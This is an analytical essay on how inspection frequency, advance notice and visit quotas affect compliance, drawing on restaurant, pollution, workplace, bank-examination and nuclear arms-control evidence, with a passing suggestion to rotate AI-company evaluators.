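In June 2002, Minneapolis began announcing half of its planned restaurant inspections. The city planned two visits a year to each restaurant, the first announced and the second unannounced. At the announced visit, the inspector first interviewed the person in charge at length about the restaurant's particular risks and explained how to control them, then carried out a normal inspection of the premises.

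Reske, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program* (2007), analysed 1,314 inspections from June 2001 to August 2003. They compared 343 surprise inspections made before a restaurant's announced visit with 157 made after one. Inspectors cited the person in charge for knowing too little about preventing foodborne disease in 43% of inspections before the announced visit and 30% after it. Citations for failing to protect food from cross-contamination fell from 20% to 9%. Neither rate changed significantly in restaurants that had only surprise inspections.

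These are real improvements on two important measures, but the study has weaknesses. The city did not choose restaurants at random, and those that got announced visits had started out worse on several counts, so some might have improved anyway. Five other critical violations, including food kept at the wrong temperature, did not improve significantly. Complaints of foodborne illness at restaurants with announced visits rose from 14.6 to 24.9 per 1,000 restaurant-months. Reske and colleagues suggest that the inspectors had encouraged people to report illness, and that larger restaurants, which attract more complaints, were more likely to get an announced visit. There were too few confirmed outbreaks to tell whether the food had become safer.

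The Minneapolis results contradict Makofske's less than they first seem to. Inspectors recorded a median of two critical violations at announced visits, compared with four at the surprise visits before them. Reske and colleagues attribute this to inspectors spending more time on teaching than on enforcement, but restaurants cleaning up before the announced visits could also explain it. They measured the later improvement with surprise inspections. The study therefore supports announcing a visit to teach, but it can't separate the effect of the notice from that of the interview. An inspector who arrived unannounced and then talked with the manager for an hour might have done just as well.

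A Danish trial is a more serious challenge to the case for surprise, because it assigned notice at random. Ehlers and colleagues (2017) divided 23 public hospitals into two groups, one with announced accreditation surveys and one with unannounced surveys. The surveyors found similar levels of non-compliance in both groups, with no statistically significant difference. The trial was small, and all the hospitals had agreed to take part, so the unannounced group knew a survey was coming, but not when. Still, an effect as large as the one in Maricopa County would probably have shown up.

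One possible explanation is that many accreditation standards concern procedures, training and records, which a large hospital can't put in order in a few days. I think this is a better explanation than that hospital surveys measure nothing that matters, for which the evidence is mixed. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review of earlier studies, describes several from Denmark and the United States in which patients at hospitals that complied closely with the standards were less likely to die, and others that found no such link.

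### More visits, with different results

The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat worked with researchers to test inspection frequency in a trial of 960 heavily polluting plants. They randomly assigned 481 plants to extra inspections and 479 to the usual regime. Each plant in the first group was guaranteed an inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that ran the project. That comes to about three a year, and the programme more than doubled the number of inspections compared with the other group.

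The extra inspections improved compliance only slightly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, think they went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose its own targets, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. The trial assigned the extra inspections at random, so they found fewer extreme violators. Duflo and colleagues used the results to model how the regulator picks its targets, and estimated that an inspection it chooses reduces pollution three times as much as a randomly assigned one. This estimate also comes from a simulation, and the regulator's choices were far from perfect because it had poor information about the plants' pollution.

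Most quotas cap visits to each inspected party separately. A limit of four inspections per plant would not have affected the half of Gujarat's plants that inspectors visited less than once a year, but it would have removed six of the ten visits to a plant that the regulator thought especially dirty. These visits were probably the most useful.

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, matched 409 of those workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspected workplaces went on to have 9.4% fewer injuries, and the cost of their injury claims fell by 26%, as Levine told a congressional subcommittee that year. The improvement lasted for at least five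 years.

Levine and colleagues used insurance claims to measure injuries instead of the injury logs that employers must keep. Inspectors often find gaps in these logs and order the employer to fill them, so an inspection can make a workplace look more dangerous on paper. Inspections don't affect insurance claims in this way. The sample contains only firms with a single site and at least ten employees, and it leaves out inspections that followed an accident or a complaint. The study also can't show whether the threat of inspection alone made workplaces in the comparison group safer, in which case the total benefit would be larger.

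Random selection can't be the whole explanation for Gujarat's disappointing result, because California selected at random too. But the California study compared workplaces that were inspected with similar ones that were not selected, while the Gujarat study compared plants inspected about three times a year with plants inspected less than half as often. A third visit to a plant whose owner already knows that it pollutes reveals less than a first visit, which can uncover an unguarded machine that nobody had thought about.

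The two cases probably also differ in what happens after the visit. Injury claims cost each California firm an average of about $25,000 a year, so a firm that becomes safer saves money, and a guard on a machine keeps working after the inspector has left. Levine thinks inspections may help by informing employers and making them more aware of hazards, as well as by making them fix violations. A factory that cleans its emissions, by contrast, has to keep paying to do so, and its neighbours get most of the benefit. It needs a continuing reason to comply, and more visits will provide one only if they lead to penalties. According to Makofske's summary of the Gujarat trial, the extra visits led to more citations but no fall in average emissions. However, neither study tested this explanation directly.

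Maricopa County's records also support targeting inspections rather than visiting every establishment equally. Among establishments in the higher risk classes, those with the worst inspections in 2018 deteriorated the most under video inspection. Their severity-weighted violations at the first surprise visit afterwards were 46% above the earlier average. Establishments with spotless records in 2018 hardly changed. Makofske proposes moving some visits from low-risk kitchens with clean records to high-risk kitchens with serious violations, which would need no additional inspectors. However, a kitchen may have a clean record because it is good at spotting inspectors, so the records used for targeting should come from visits that were hard to predict.

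Who makes the visit also matters. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) examined restaurant inspections in Florida from 2003 to 2010 and found that an inspector new to a restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than a returning inspector on a second visit. Some of the gap arose because inspectors differ in strictness and in what they look for, and some because a newcomer looks at the restaurant afresh. Each further visit by the same inspector reduced reported violations by only 0.7% to 1.9%. An agency limited to a few visits could therefore find more violations by rotating its inspectors.

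### How quickly a fault can disappear

The Las Vegas study offers the clearest evidence on which faults restaurants can hide when they have warning of an inspection. Restaurants later in an inspector's sequence may have between a few minutes and a few hours to prepare. Those inspected first had 31% more critical violations and 14.5% more major ones than those inspected later, and Makofske found that the difference came mainly from violations that staff could fix quickly. There was no significant difference in hazards that require immediate closure, many of which would take longer than a few hours to repair. These hazards were rare, so this result is weak evidence by itself.

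As expected from the theory, advance notice does the most harm where problems can be cleaned up quickly. This difference in speed explains much of the disagreement between the studies. A cook can throw out a tray of warm chicken while the inspector is still next door, and a nursing home can raise its staffing over several weeks as an inspection comes due, but a hospital would need far longer to rebuild its training and records.

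Announced and unannounced visits also serve different purposes. An appointment helps an inspector who wants to teach, because the manager can be there with time to talk and the right papers ready. An inspector who wants to see how the kitchen runs on an ordinary day has to come unannounced. Minneapolis could do both because it planned two visits a year to each restaurant, whereas a quota of one would have forced it to choose between them.

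## Bank supervision and the length of the examination cycle

A bank examiner has to judge whether borrowers will repay their loans over several years, whereas a restaurant inspector mostly checks whether the kitchen is clean today. The examiner's judgement goes out of date after the visit. US law has limited the time between bank examinations since the early 1990s, and Congress has changed the limit often enough for economists to measure what happens when examiners stay away longer.

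### How a bank examination works

Three federal agencies examine US commercial banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) covers national banks. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) cover state-chartered banks, alongside the states' own examiners.

A team of examiners visits the bank and looks at its capital, the quality of its assets (mostly loans), its management, its earnings, its liquidity (whether it can pay depositors who want to withdraw) and its sensitivity to market risk. The initials spell CAMELS. The examiners rate each area, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (the best) to 5. A rating of 3 or worse means they are worried. Only supervisors and the bank's senior managers know the rating.

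Banks also file regular financial reports, and between visits the agencies use statistical models to search these reports for signs of trouble. *How Frequently Should Banks Be Examined?* (Lopez, 1999) explains that visits still matter because examiners can check that the reports are accurate and gather confidential information that the reports leave out.

A 1991 law requires a full on-site examination of banks at least every 12 months, but allows 18 months for small, sound banks. *Expanded Examination Cycle For Certain Small Insured Institutions*, a 1998 rule from the Federal Reserve, OCC, FDIC and OTS, lists six conditions for the longer cycle. The bank must be below a size limit, be well capitalized and well managed, and have an overall rating of 1 or 2. It must not be under a formal enforcement order or have come under new control in the past year.

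These frequencies are minimums, unlike a landlord's limit of four visits a year, so the agencies may examine any bank more often. They seldom do so at small, sound banks. Rezende and Wu (2013), in *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, found that examiners generally visited banks below the size limit every 500 to 550 days, which is close to 18 months, and banks above it every 350 to 450 days. Permitting a longer gap therefore makes examinations less frequent, much as a quota would.

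### From $100 million to $6 billion

The size limit for the 18-month cycle has risen repeatedly.

| Change | Largest bank that could qualify, by total assets |
|---|---|
| 1991 law | $100 million, with a rating of 1 |
| 1994 law | $250 million with a rating of 1, or $100 million with a rating of 2 |
| 1997 rule | $250 million, with a rating of 1 or 2 |
| 2006 law | $500 million |
| 2015 law | $1 billion |
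| 2018 law | $3 billion |
| 2026 law | $6 billion |

In 1998 the agencies argued that a longer cycle would reduce the burden on well-run small banks and let examiners concentrate on riskier ones, while off-site monitoring would catch any problems between visits. When the limit rose to $3 billion, they said that examining the banks less often "should not appreciably increase their risk of financial deterioration or failure", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Issue Final Rule Extending Exam Cycle for More Banks* (2018).

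The agencies last raised the size limit in September 2026, as a housing law required. They estimate that up to 188 more banks may qualify for the 18-month examination cycle (Sanneh 2026, *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle*). The tests of capital, management, enforcement history and ratings have not changed (Gayed 2026, *The Bank Exam Cycle Just Doubled. The Risk Test Did Not*). But the limit is now sixty times what it was in 1991, while consumer prices have less than tripled, so most of the increase since 1991 extends the exemption to larger banks rather than keeping up with inflation.

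The FDIC allows much longer gaps between examinations of whether banks obey consumer protection law and serve their local communities. The FDIC's *Examination and Visitation Frequency* (2025) sets an interval of 66 to 78 months for well-rated banks with up to $350 million in assets, 54 to 66 months for those with up to $3 billion, and 24 to 36 months for larger ones. Examiners return within one or two years if a bank does badly.

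About halfway through the two longer cycles, FDIC examiners analyse the bank's risks and decide whether to visit early. They may visit early only if they have a "sufficient, articulable reason" why the matter can't wait for the next scheduled examination. This need to justify an early visit is closer to a true access limit than the 18-month rule is. It also makes the timing highly predictable, since a small bank that has just passed an examination can expect more than five years before the next full one.

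The OCC has also loosened its own requirements. Since January 2026, it no longer requires fixed examination procedures at community banks beyond those required by law, and it has told examiners to fit their work to each bank's risks. The 12-month and 18-month limits still apply because they are set by statute.

The rating system may change too. Campbell (2026), in *Ready or not, bank examination is changing for good*, describes a proposal by the agencies' joint council to reshape CAMELS. A bank needs a 1 or 2 to qualify for the 18-month cycle, so making those ratings easier to get would mean fewer examinations, even if the size limit stayed the same.

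### How quickly a rating goes out of date

Hirtle and Lopez (1999) tried to measure how long an examination's findings remain useful. They used the ratings that federal and state examiners gave banks from 1989 to 1995, and matched each rating to the bank's previous rating and its financial reports from the quarter before the examination.

They then built two statistical models to predict a bank's next rating. The off-site model used only the financial reports. The examination model added the bank's previous rating, with a weight that could vary with the rating's age. Any advantage of the examination model should therefore come from what examiners had learned beyond the reports.

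Hirtle and Lopez fitted both models to one year's data and used them to forecast the next year's ratings. Each model gave a probability for every possible rating, and they judged a model better if it gave a higher probability to the rating the bank actually received. For example, if a bank received a 2, a model that had given that rating an 80% chance beat one that had given it 40%.

In 1990 and 1991, when many US banks were in trouble, the previous rating improved the forecast until it was 6 to 7 quarters old. In the calmer years that followed, it helped for 10 to 12 quarters. For banks whose previous rating was 3 or worse, the rating stopped helping after 3 to 6 quarters, whatever the state of the industry.

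These figures are upper limits on the time between examinations. After 6 to 12 quarters, an old rating adds almost no information to what is in the reports, so a sensible supervisor would return before then. Lopez concludes that the annual examination required by the 1991 law is reasonable, especially for troubled banks and in bad times.

In good years, a healthy bank's rating stays useful for comfortably longer than the six quarters of an 18-month cycle, but at the rate ratings decayed in 1990 and 1991, it would have lost nearly all its usefulness by the time examiners came back. The agencies can examine banks more often when conditions worsen, but only if they notice in time and have the staff. In the early to mid-1980s, some of them cut examinations from about one a year to one every two years to save on staff, then had to hire more examiners as banks' problems grew later in the decade.

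The rule rightly denies the longer cycle to troubled banks, whose ratings go out of date fastest, but it identifies those banks partly by their last rating. A bank that earned a 2 and then began making reckless loans would stay on the longer cycle unless its reports showed the problem.

The economists Cole and Gunther found a much faster decay. By the third quarter after an examination, a model using public financial data predicted bank survival more accurately than the examination rating did. This is consistent with Hirtle and Lopez's finding, because they asked whether an old rating added anything to fresh reports, and it can do so even when the reports alone predict better than the rating.

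The next rating is also an imperfect measure of a bank's true condition, because the next examiners can read the previous rating and may be reluctant to depart from it. If so, old ratings would predict new ones even after the information behind them had become useless, and that information would decay faster than Hirtle and Lopez estimated.

Off-site monitoring can fill some of the gap between visits, but only if agencies keep doing it and banks report honestly. Bisetti (2020), in *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, studied banks after the Federal Reserve unexpectedly reduced its off-site surveillance of them. The banks manipulated their reported earnings more, and the market value of their shares fell by 7% relative to book value. They also appear to have spent more on internal audits, which suggests that the government had been giving shareholders some useful monitoring for free.

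### Banks on either side of the size limit

Examiners visit weak banks more often, so a simple comparison can make frequent examinations look useless or even harmful. Rezende and Wu avoided this problem by comparing banks just above and just below the size limit for the 18-month cycle. All the banks in their main sample met the other five conditions for that cycle. A bank with $251 million in assets is much like one with $249 million, except that the law requires examiners to visit it more often.

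Other rules might also begin to apply at $250 million and affect banks' performance. But the limit moved to $500 million during the study period, 1994 to 2012, so Rezende and Wu could check what happened at each size when it was the limit and when it was not, and subtract any difference present in both periods.

Crossing the limit shortened the gap between examinations by 98 days on average. Rezende and Wu estimated that a gap 100 days shorter reduced the share of loans that were overdue or no longer earning interest by 0.64 percentage points the following year, from an average of about 1%. The share of loans that banks wrote off as lost fell by 0.09 points from an average of about 0.4%. Return on equity, a measure of profit, rose by 1.68 points from about 12%.

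Interest income did not change significantly, so the extra profit probably came from smaller losses on bad loans. Three years later, the effect on profit had disappeared, but overdue loans were still 0.43 points lower.

The direction of these results is more believable than their size. It would be surprising if examining a bank three months earlier got rid of nearly two-thirds of its bad loans. The estimate falls to 0.42 points for national banks alone, though it grows for only those banks very close to the limits. The results probably don't come from banks hiding bad loans, because more examinations should make that harder and so raise the reported figure, but it fell.

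These results cast doubt on the agencies' claim that a longer cycle does not appreciably increase the risk of deterioration. The banks in the study were small, well capitalised and well rated, the kind the exemption was meant for, and they still made worse loans when examiners came less often. Rezende and Wu did not measure whether more of these banks failed.

Their findings may not carry over to the banks that qualified in 2026, which are about ten times as large. Emmons (2012), in *Discussion of "The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance"*, argued that an earlier draft of their paper was really a study of small US banks and could not support general conclusions about supervision. Larger banks may have better internal controls, which would make a missed examination matter less, but a bank with $5 billion in assets does more damage if it fails.

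### An office move that drove the supervisors away

A much larger cut in supervision happened by accident in 1983. Until then, an office in Little Rock, Arkansas, had supervised savings and loan associations across five southern states. These institutions took deposits and mainly made home loans. After years of lobbying by Texas politicians, the office moved to Dallas at short notice and offered its staff little help to relocate. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned.

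*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that only two field supervisors remained for nearly 500 institutions. The number of examinations per institution fell by 28%. Many of the remaining examinations lasted less than a day instead of the usual several days, so this figure understates the change. Supervision took about two years to return to normal.

Kandrac and Schlusche compared the region's federally chartered associations with those elsewhere in the country, which followed the same regulations. They looked at commercial property loans, construction loans and certain investments in subsidiaries, all risky activities that Congress had recently allowed these institutions to take on. After the move, the share of assets in these activities rose by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the affected region than elsewhere, and by the end of 1985 the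 difference was more than 7 points. By the mid-1980s, these institutions' capital averaged only about 3.5% of their assets, so fairly modest losses on the additional loans could have made many of them insolvent.

The affected institutions also grew 15% to 21% faster than others. They reported slightly higher capital relative to assets, but only because they made more use of accounting devices that inflated the figure. Without these, their capital ratio fell by about one percentage point compared with institutions elsewhere. An off-site monitor who trusted the reported ratio would have thought they were getting safer.

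In early 1986 the other regional offices lent 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week examination campaign. Many institutions had not been thoroughly examined in two or three years. The growth in risky lending stopped, and staff made more than 500 criminal referrals. The timing is good evidence that the lack of supervision had encouraged the risk-taking.

Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the gap in supervision caused about 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion. This is a rough estimate. They calculated how much each kind of risk raised the chance of failure in other regions, then applied those rates to the extra risks in the affected region.

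Two findings count against the most obvious alternative explanation, the boom and bust in oil that badly affected Texas and Louisiana. Risky lending also rose in Arkansas compared with neighbouring Missouri, and neither state depended much on oil. Commercial banks in the affected region, which had different supervisors, showed no similar increase.

The episode is weaker evidence about the difference between 12-month and 18-month examination cycles. Examinations became fewer and much shorter, and the supervisor lost almost everyone with the experience to interpret the results. Kandrac and Schlusche's *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021) can't separate these effects. The institutions also had little capital and new freedom to take risks, so they had more reason to gamble than a well-capitalised bank does today.

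### Examiners with a desk at the bank

The agencies have long supervised the largest banks continuously instead of visiting once a year. The OCC has stationed teams of resident examiners at the biggest national banks, and a quota on visits would do little to limit their access because they work on site. The examiners attend meetings, read internal reports and carry out a series of narrower reviews that together make up the annual examination.

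Examiners with constant access to a bank may start to see things as the bank does, which economists call regulatory capture. They work alongside the bank's staff, depend on them for information and may hope to work there one day. In 2009 David Beim, a Columbia University professor, reviewed supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York at its president's request. He found that the New York Fed's staff were too deferential to the banks and reluctant to speak up. One person he interviewed said they had seen capture set in within three weeks.

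The best-known case is Carmen Segarra's. The New York Fed assigned her to Goldman Sachs in 2011 and dismissed her the following year. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that the finding was the reason for her dismissal, and a court threw out her lawsuit. She had secretly recorded many of their meetings, and the recordings, some of which journalists published in 2014, show supervisors hesitating to confront the bank. But one examiner's experience can't show how common the problem is.

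Studies of supervisors' offices suggest that supervision usually works better when the office is close to the bank. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, found that banks lent more and took more risks after their supervisor's local office closed. These banks then had larger loan losses and failed more often in the 2008–09 crisis. Nearby supervisors seem to have made banks set money aside for bad loans sooner, limited large payouts to shareholders and given useful advice.

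CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017) reports a similar result for OCC field offices. After an office closed, the ratio of capital to assets at affected banks fell by 3.7% relative to other banks in the same metropolitan area. This suggests that living near a bank did not make supervisors too friendly, since closing the office should then have made banks safer.

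More supervisory attention also appears to help at large banks. The biggest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra supervisory time, even if they would rank lower in another district. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in their own districts. The banks that got more attention held less risky loans and had steadier results, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

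None of these studies compares resident examiners with visiting ones. A supervisor with an office across town still returns to government colleagues, whereas a resident examiner may spend most of the week among bankers. Large banks might have been even safer if visiting examiners had spent the same number of hours supervising them.

There is better evidence that supervisors differ in strictness. Rezende and Wu summarise a study by Agarwal and colleagues, which looked at state banks that federal and state examiners take turns examining. After a federal examination, banks reported more bad loans and lower profits, largely because they had to report more honestly. Alternating between agencies gives a bank less chance to develop a comfortable relationship with either. Similarly, a new inspector finds more violations in a restaurant. Rotating the evaluators who work inside AI companies would also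 be a sensible precaution.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, a day after its customers withdrew $42 billion. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full. When the losses became public, customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money before others did.

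Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had enough access to find many of its weaknesses before it failed in March 2023. A dedicated Federal Reserve team had been responsible for the bank since 2021. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. In November 2021 supervisors criticised its planning for a loss of funding, and in May 2022 they criticised its risk management. They began preparing an enforcement agreement that summer but still had not issued it when the bank collapsed more than seven months later.

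Access did not guarantee that examiners would judge the bank's risks correctly either. They had noticed problems with its management of interest-rate risk in several earlier examinations, but did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They were planning to lower the relevant rating when the bank failed. More visits would probably have added to the list of open findings without making the bank sell any bonds.

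Supervisors can also be too strict. *Supervising failing banks* (2026) notes complaints that they restrict credit too much, as well as complaints that they overlook risks or delay acting on them. Regulators in 2026 have been more concerned about excessive supervision. In August the OCC and the FDIC finalised a rule that directs examiners toward material financial risks and limits how far back they may look, according to Sanneh's *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (2026). Since November 2, examiners have been able to issue a Matter Requiring Attention, a formal criticism that the bank must address, only for a violation of law or likely material harm to the bank's finances. The FDIC is also closing most of its existing criticisms, according to Gayed's *Most Open Bank Exam Criticisms Are Going Away. Small Banks Win* (2026).

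The failure of Silicon Valley Bank offers some support for the new rule. Examiners with fewer criticisms to follow up might have focused sooner on the bank's bonds and uninsured deposits. But the rule also requires examiners to show that serious harm is likely before they can formally object, and even without that requirement, they were too slow to object to the risk that brought the bank down.

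## Treaty inspections with quotas and hours of notice

Arms treaties contain unusually exact limits on access, some of them stated in hours, because the inspected states negotiate in advance how many visits they will accept, how much warning they will get and what inspectors can see. As a result, arms inspectors who are worried often can't send in more people, although bank supervisors usually can.

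### Eighteen visits a year

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, was in force from February 2011 to February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Up to ten could be Type One inspections, at bases with deployed missiles or bombers. Up to eight could be Type Two inspections, at places such as storage sites and repair plants that held only non-deployed weapons.

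The inspecting side had to give at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming, but it named the site only after the team had landed. The host therefore had far less time to prepare any particular base. Once the site was named, the host had to stop moving missiles and launchers out of it.

At a missile base, the host told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, says these checks took place at short notice. The host could cover the warheads, so the inspectors saw how many there were but not how they were made. If the host said a covered object was not a warhead, the inspectors could hold a radiation detector to it.

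One missile per visit is a small sample. If a tenth of the missiles at every base carried an extra warhead, a single visit would have a 10% chance of finding one, and ten visits would have about a 65% chance. The check was still a real improvement on START I, the 1991 treaty, which assigned a standard number of warheads to each type of missile regardless of how many it carried. In July 2009 the United States reported more than 5,900 deployed warheads under those rules, while the Pentagon put the true number below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

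Critics of New START objected that it allowed only 18 inspections a year, down from 28 under START I. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that the 18 inspections had to cover only 35 Russian sites, compared with 70 sites in four countries under START I. It also quoted Admiral Mullen, then the top US military officer, as saying that there would be almost twice as many inspections per site. That is true only if each Type One inspection counts as two because it did work that used to need two visits. The number of visits per site rose by about 29%, from 0.40 to 0.51 a year.

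The yearly quota allowed half as many visits as there were sites, so a Russian base could expect American inspectors about once every two years. All 35 sites still risked inspection while any visits remained, because inspectors could use a visit at any of them. This made visits worth saving, as the theory of inspection games predicts, and worth using to check what satellites can't show. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, for example, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone.

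Unused visits did not carry over to the next year, so neither side saved them for long. The two countries carried out 328 inspections. Nine full years at 18 visits per country per year account for 324, and the last four took place in the opening weeks of the tenth year. A side that used up its quota early could not inspect again until the following February. This gap probably mattered less than it would in restaurant inspections, because loading extra warheads onto enough missiles to make a military difference takes months, and so does removing them.

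Inspections stopped in March 2020, almost six years before the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Both sides paused them because of COVID-19. In August 2022, during talks on restarting them, Russia declared its sites temporarily exempt, complaining that sanctions and visa rules kept its own inspectors from travelling. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty but said it would keep to the limits on numbers. The US State Department later reported that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads throughout 2024, and that Russia might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year.

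### An interval based on how fast a bomb can be made

New START's quota of 18 visits came from bargaining. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) instead bases how often it inspects on how quickly a country could carry out the act the agency fears. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept the IAEA's checks, called safeguards.

The IAEA starts its calculation with the smallest amount of material that might be enough for a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It then estimates how long it would take to turn the material into bomb components, which its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) calls the conversion time. The estimate assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and it excludes the time to transport the material and assemble the device. The agency then sets a deadline for detecting a sudden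 diversion, called the timeliness goal, and plans inspections to meet it. The table combines these figures with the goals in the glossary's 2001 edition.

| Material | Amount that might make a bomb | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in pure compounds or fresh fuel | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
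| The same, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Enriching uranium means raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion. Low-enriched uranium, which contains less than 20% uranium-235, needs further enrichment before it is of much use in a bomb. Used fuel is intensely radioactive, and extracting its plutonium takes time.

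The goals match the conversion times only roughly, and the match is loosest for the most dangerous material. A state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could have finished bomb components about three weeks before the inspectors returned. The assumptions about what the state has already prepared are deliberately pessimistic, which offsets some of this gap, but the one-month goal for metal is still a compromise between the conversion time and what inspectors can manage.

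The agency may also relax the goals for a state once it has concluded that all nuclear material there is in peaceful use. This resembles the longer examination cycle for well-rated banks and has a similar weakness, because it relies on an earlier judgement still being true.

How much the inspectors must examine on each visit follows from the same idea. Because a bomb needs a minimum amount of material, a thief has to tamper with a minimum number of containers. If a store has *N* containers and the thief must empty *d* of them, the number to check is

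*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*))

where β is the acceptable chance of missing the theft. Suppose that 100 containers hold 1 kg of plutonium each. Taking 8 kg means emptying eight of them, so checking 25 at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one empty container. For a 20% chance, which the agency also uses, three are enough. A thief who skims a little from every container would defeat a check for empty ones, so inspectors also weigh and measure some of them more precisely.

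### Caps in person-days and notice in hours

Safeguards agreements also cap routine inspections. The smallest facilities may receive no more than one a year. For larger facilities, the cap is in person-days, each of which allows one inspector up to eight hours of access. A reactor or sealed store has a cap of 50 person-days a year. For plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the annual cap is either 450 person-days or 30 times the square root of the amount of material in "effective kilograms", whichever is greater. Effective kilograms give more weight to more highly enriched uranium.

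A plant with 400 effective kilograms of plutonium would therefore have a cap of 600 person-days, enough to keep one inspector there every day of the year and a second for much of it. Four times as much plutonium would only double the cap. These limits restrict the agency less than a quota on visits would, because it can divide its days between many short inspections or a few long ones. Even within the caps, agreements require the agency to keep inspections to the minimum needed. The UK government's protocol with the agency contains similar wording, and also requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets.

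The agency must give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week's notice elsewhere. It may also carry out some routine inspections, chosen at random, without notice. Even for these, the Swiss government's *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021 (SaO)* (2021) allows a facility up to two hours after the inspectors arrive to let them in.

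States that have accepted an additional protocol also grant "complementary access" to places outside the routine system, such as uranium mines, and to other buildings on a nuclear site. The agency must give 24 hours' written notice with its reasons, but two hours' notice is enough if its inspectors are already on the site for another purpose. It may not use this access to check systematically everything a state has declared, and it requests access sparingly. In one reporting period, as pandemic restrictions were ending, it carried out 2,262 inspections and 140 complementary accesses, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

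A day's notice does less harm in nuclear inspections than in kitchen inspections because uranium leaves dust that is very hard to remove. In 2003 Iran delayed for months before letting inspectors take samples at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, and renovated the building in the meantime. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. Inspectors don't have this protection when they are checking paper records or drums that can be moved.

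For movable material, the agency uses short-notice random inspections, which it developed for plants that make reactor fuel. If inspectors visit two of these plants in different weeks, operators can cheat by moving the same truckload of uranium between them so that it is counted twice. To prevent this, the operator regularly sends data on its stock and shipments to an electronic "mailbox" before it knows whether an inspector is coming. The inspector then arrives on a random date and compares the plant with what the operator has already declared. Because the operator can't change its declarations to suit the visit, a few inspections can test the honesty of all of them, including those for days when no inspector came.

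### Surprise visits to the centrifuge hall

Uranium enrichment plants are the hardest case for safeguards because inspectors need to see the equipment that the operator most needs to hide. These plants spin uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges, linked by pipes into groups called cascades. A plant built to make reactor fuel can make bomb material if the operator connects its cascades differently. An inspector would have to look at the pipes to notice the change, but someone who studies the centrifuge hall closely might also learn how to build a centrifuge.

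Under the compromise, called "limited frequency unannounced access", inspectors may enter the cascade area at short notice, but only a limited number of times, which depends on the plant's design and operation. The arrangement applies to plants that declare enrichment of no more than 5%. Inside, inspectors may look around, measure radiation, take samples, and apply or check seals. The list of permitted activities probably protects the technology more than the cap on visits does, since a spy could learn a lot on a first visit. A short delay at the door gives staff time to cover a sensitive component, but far too little to re-pipe a cascade.

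At these plants, the agency aims to detect the production and diversion of 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form within a month, and the diversion of 75 kg in less enriched forms within a year, according to *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009). The one-month target is based on the assumption that a month's cheating would yield roughly enough uranium for one bomb, but at a large modern plant it could yield enough for many more.

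*Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) considers an example plant that has eight units and could fuel about 30 large reactors. The operator rearranges one unit to make weapons-grade uranium and feeds it with low-enriched uranium from the other seven. With ten days' stock saved up, the plant could make enough for 17 bombs in a month, or about one every two days. These figures are offered only as a rough guide and exclude the time needed to change the pipes. Still, an inspection interval that was adequate for a small plant is too long for this one, although the material and the conversion time are the same.

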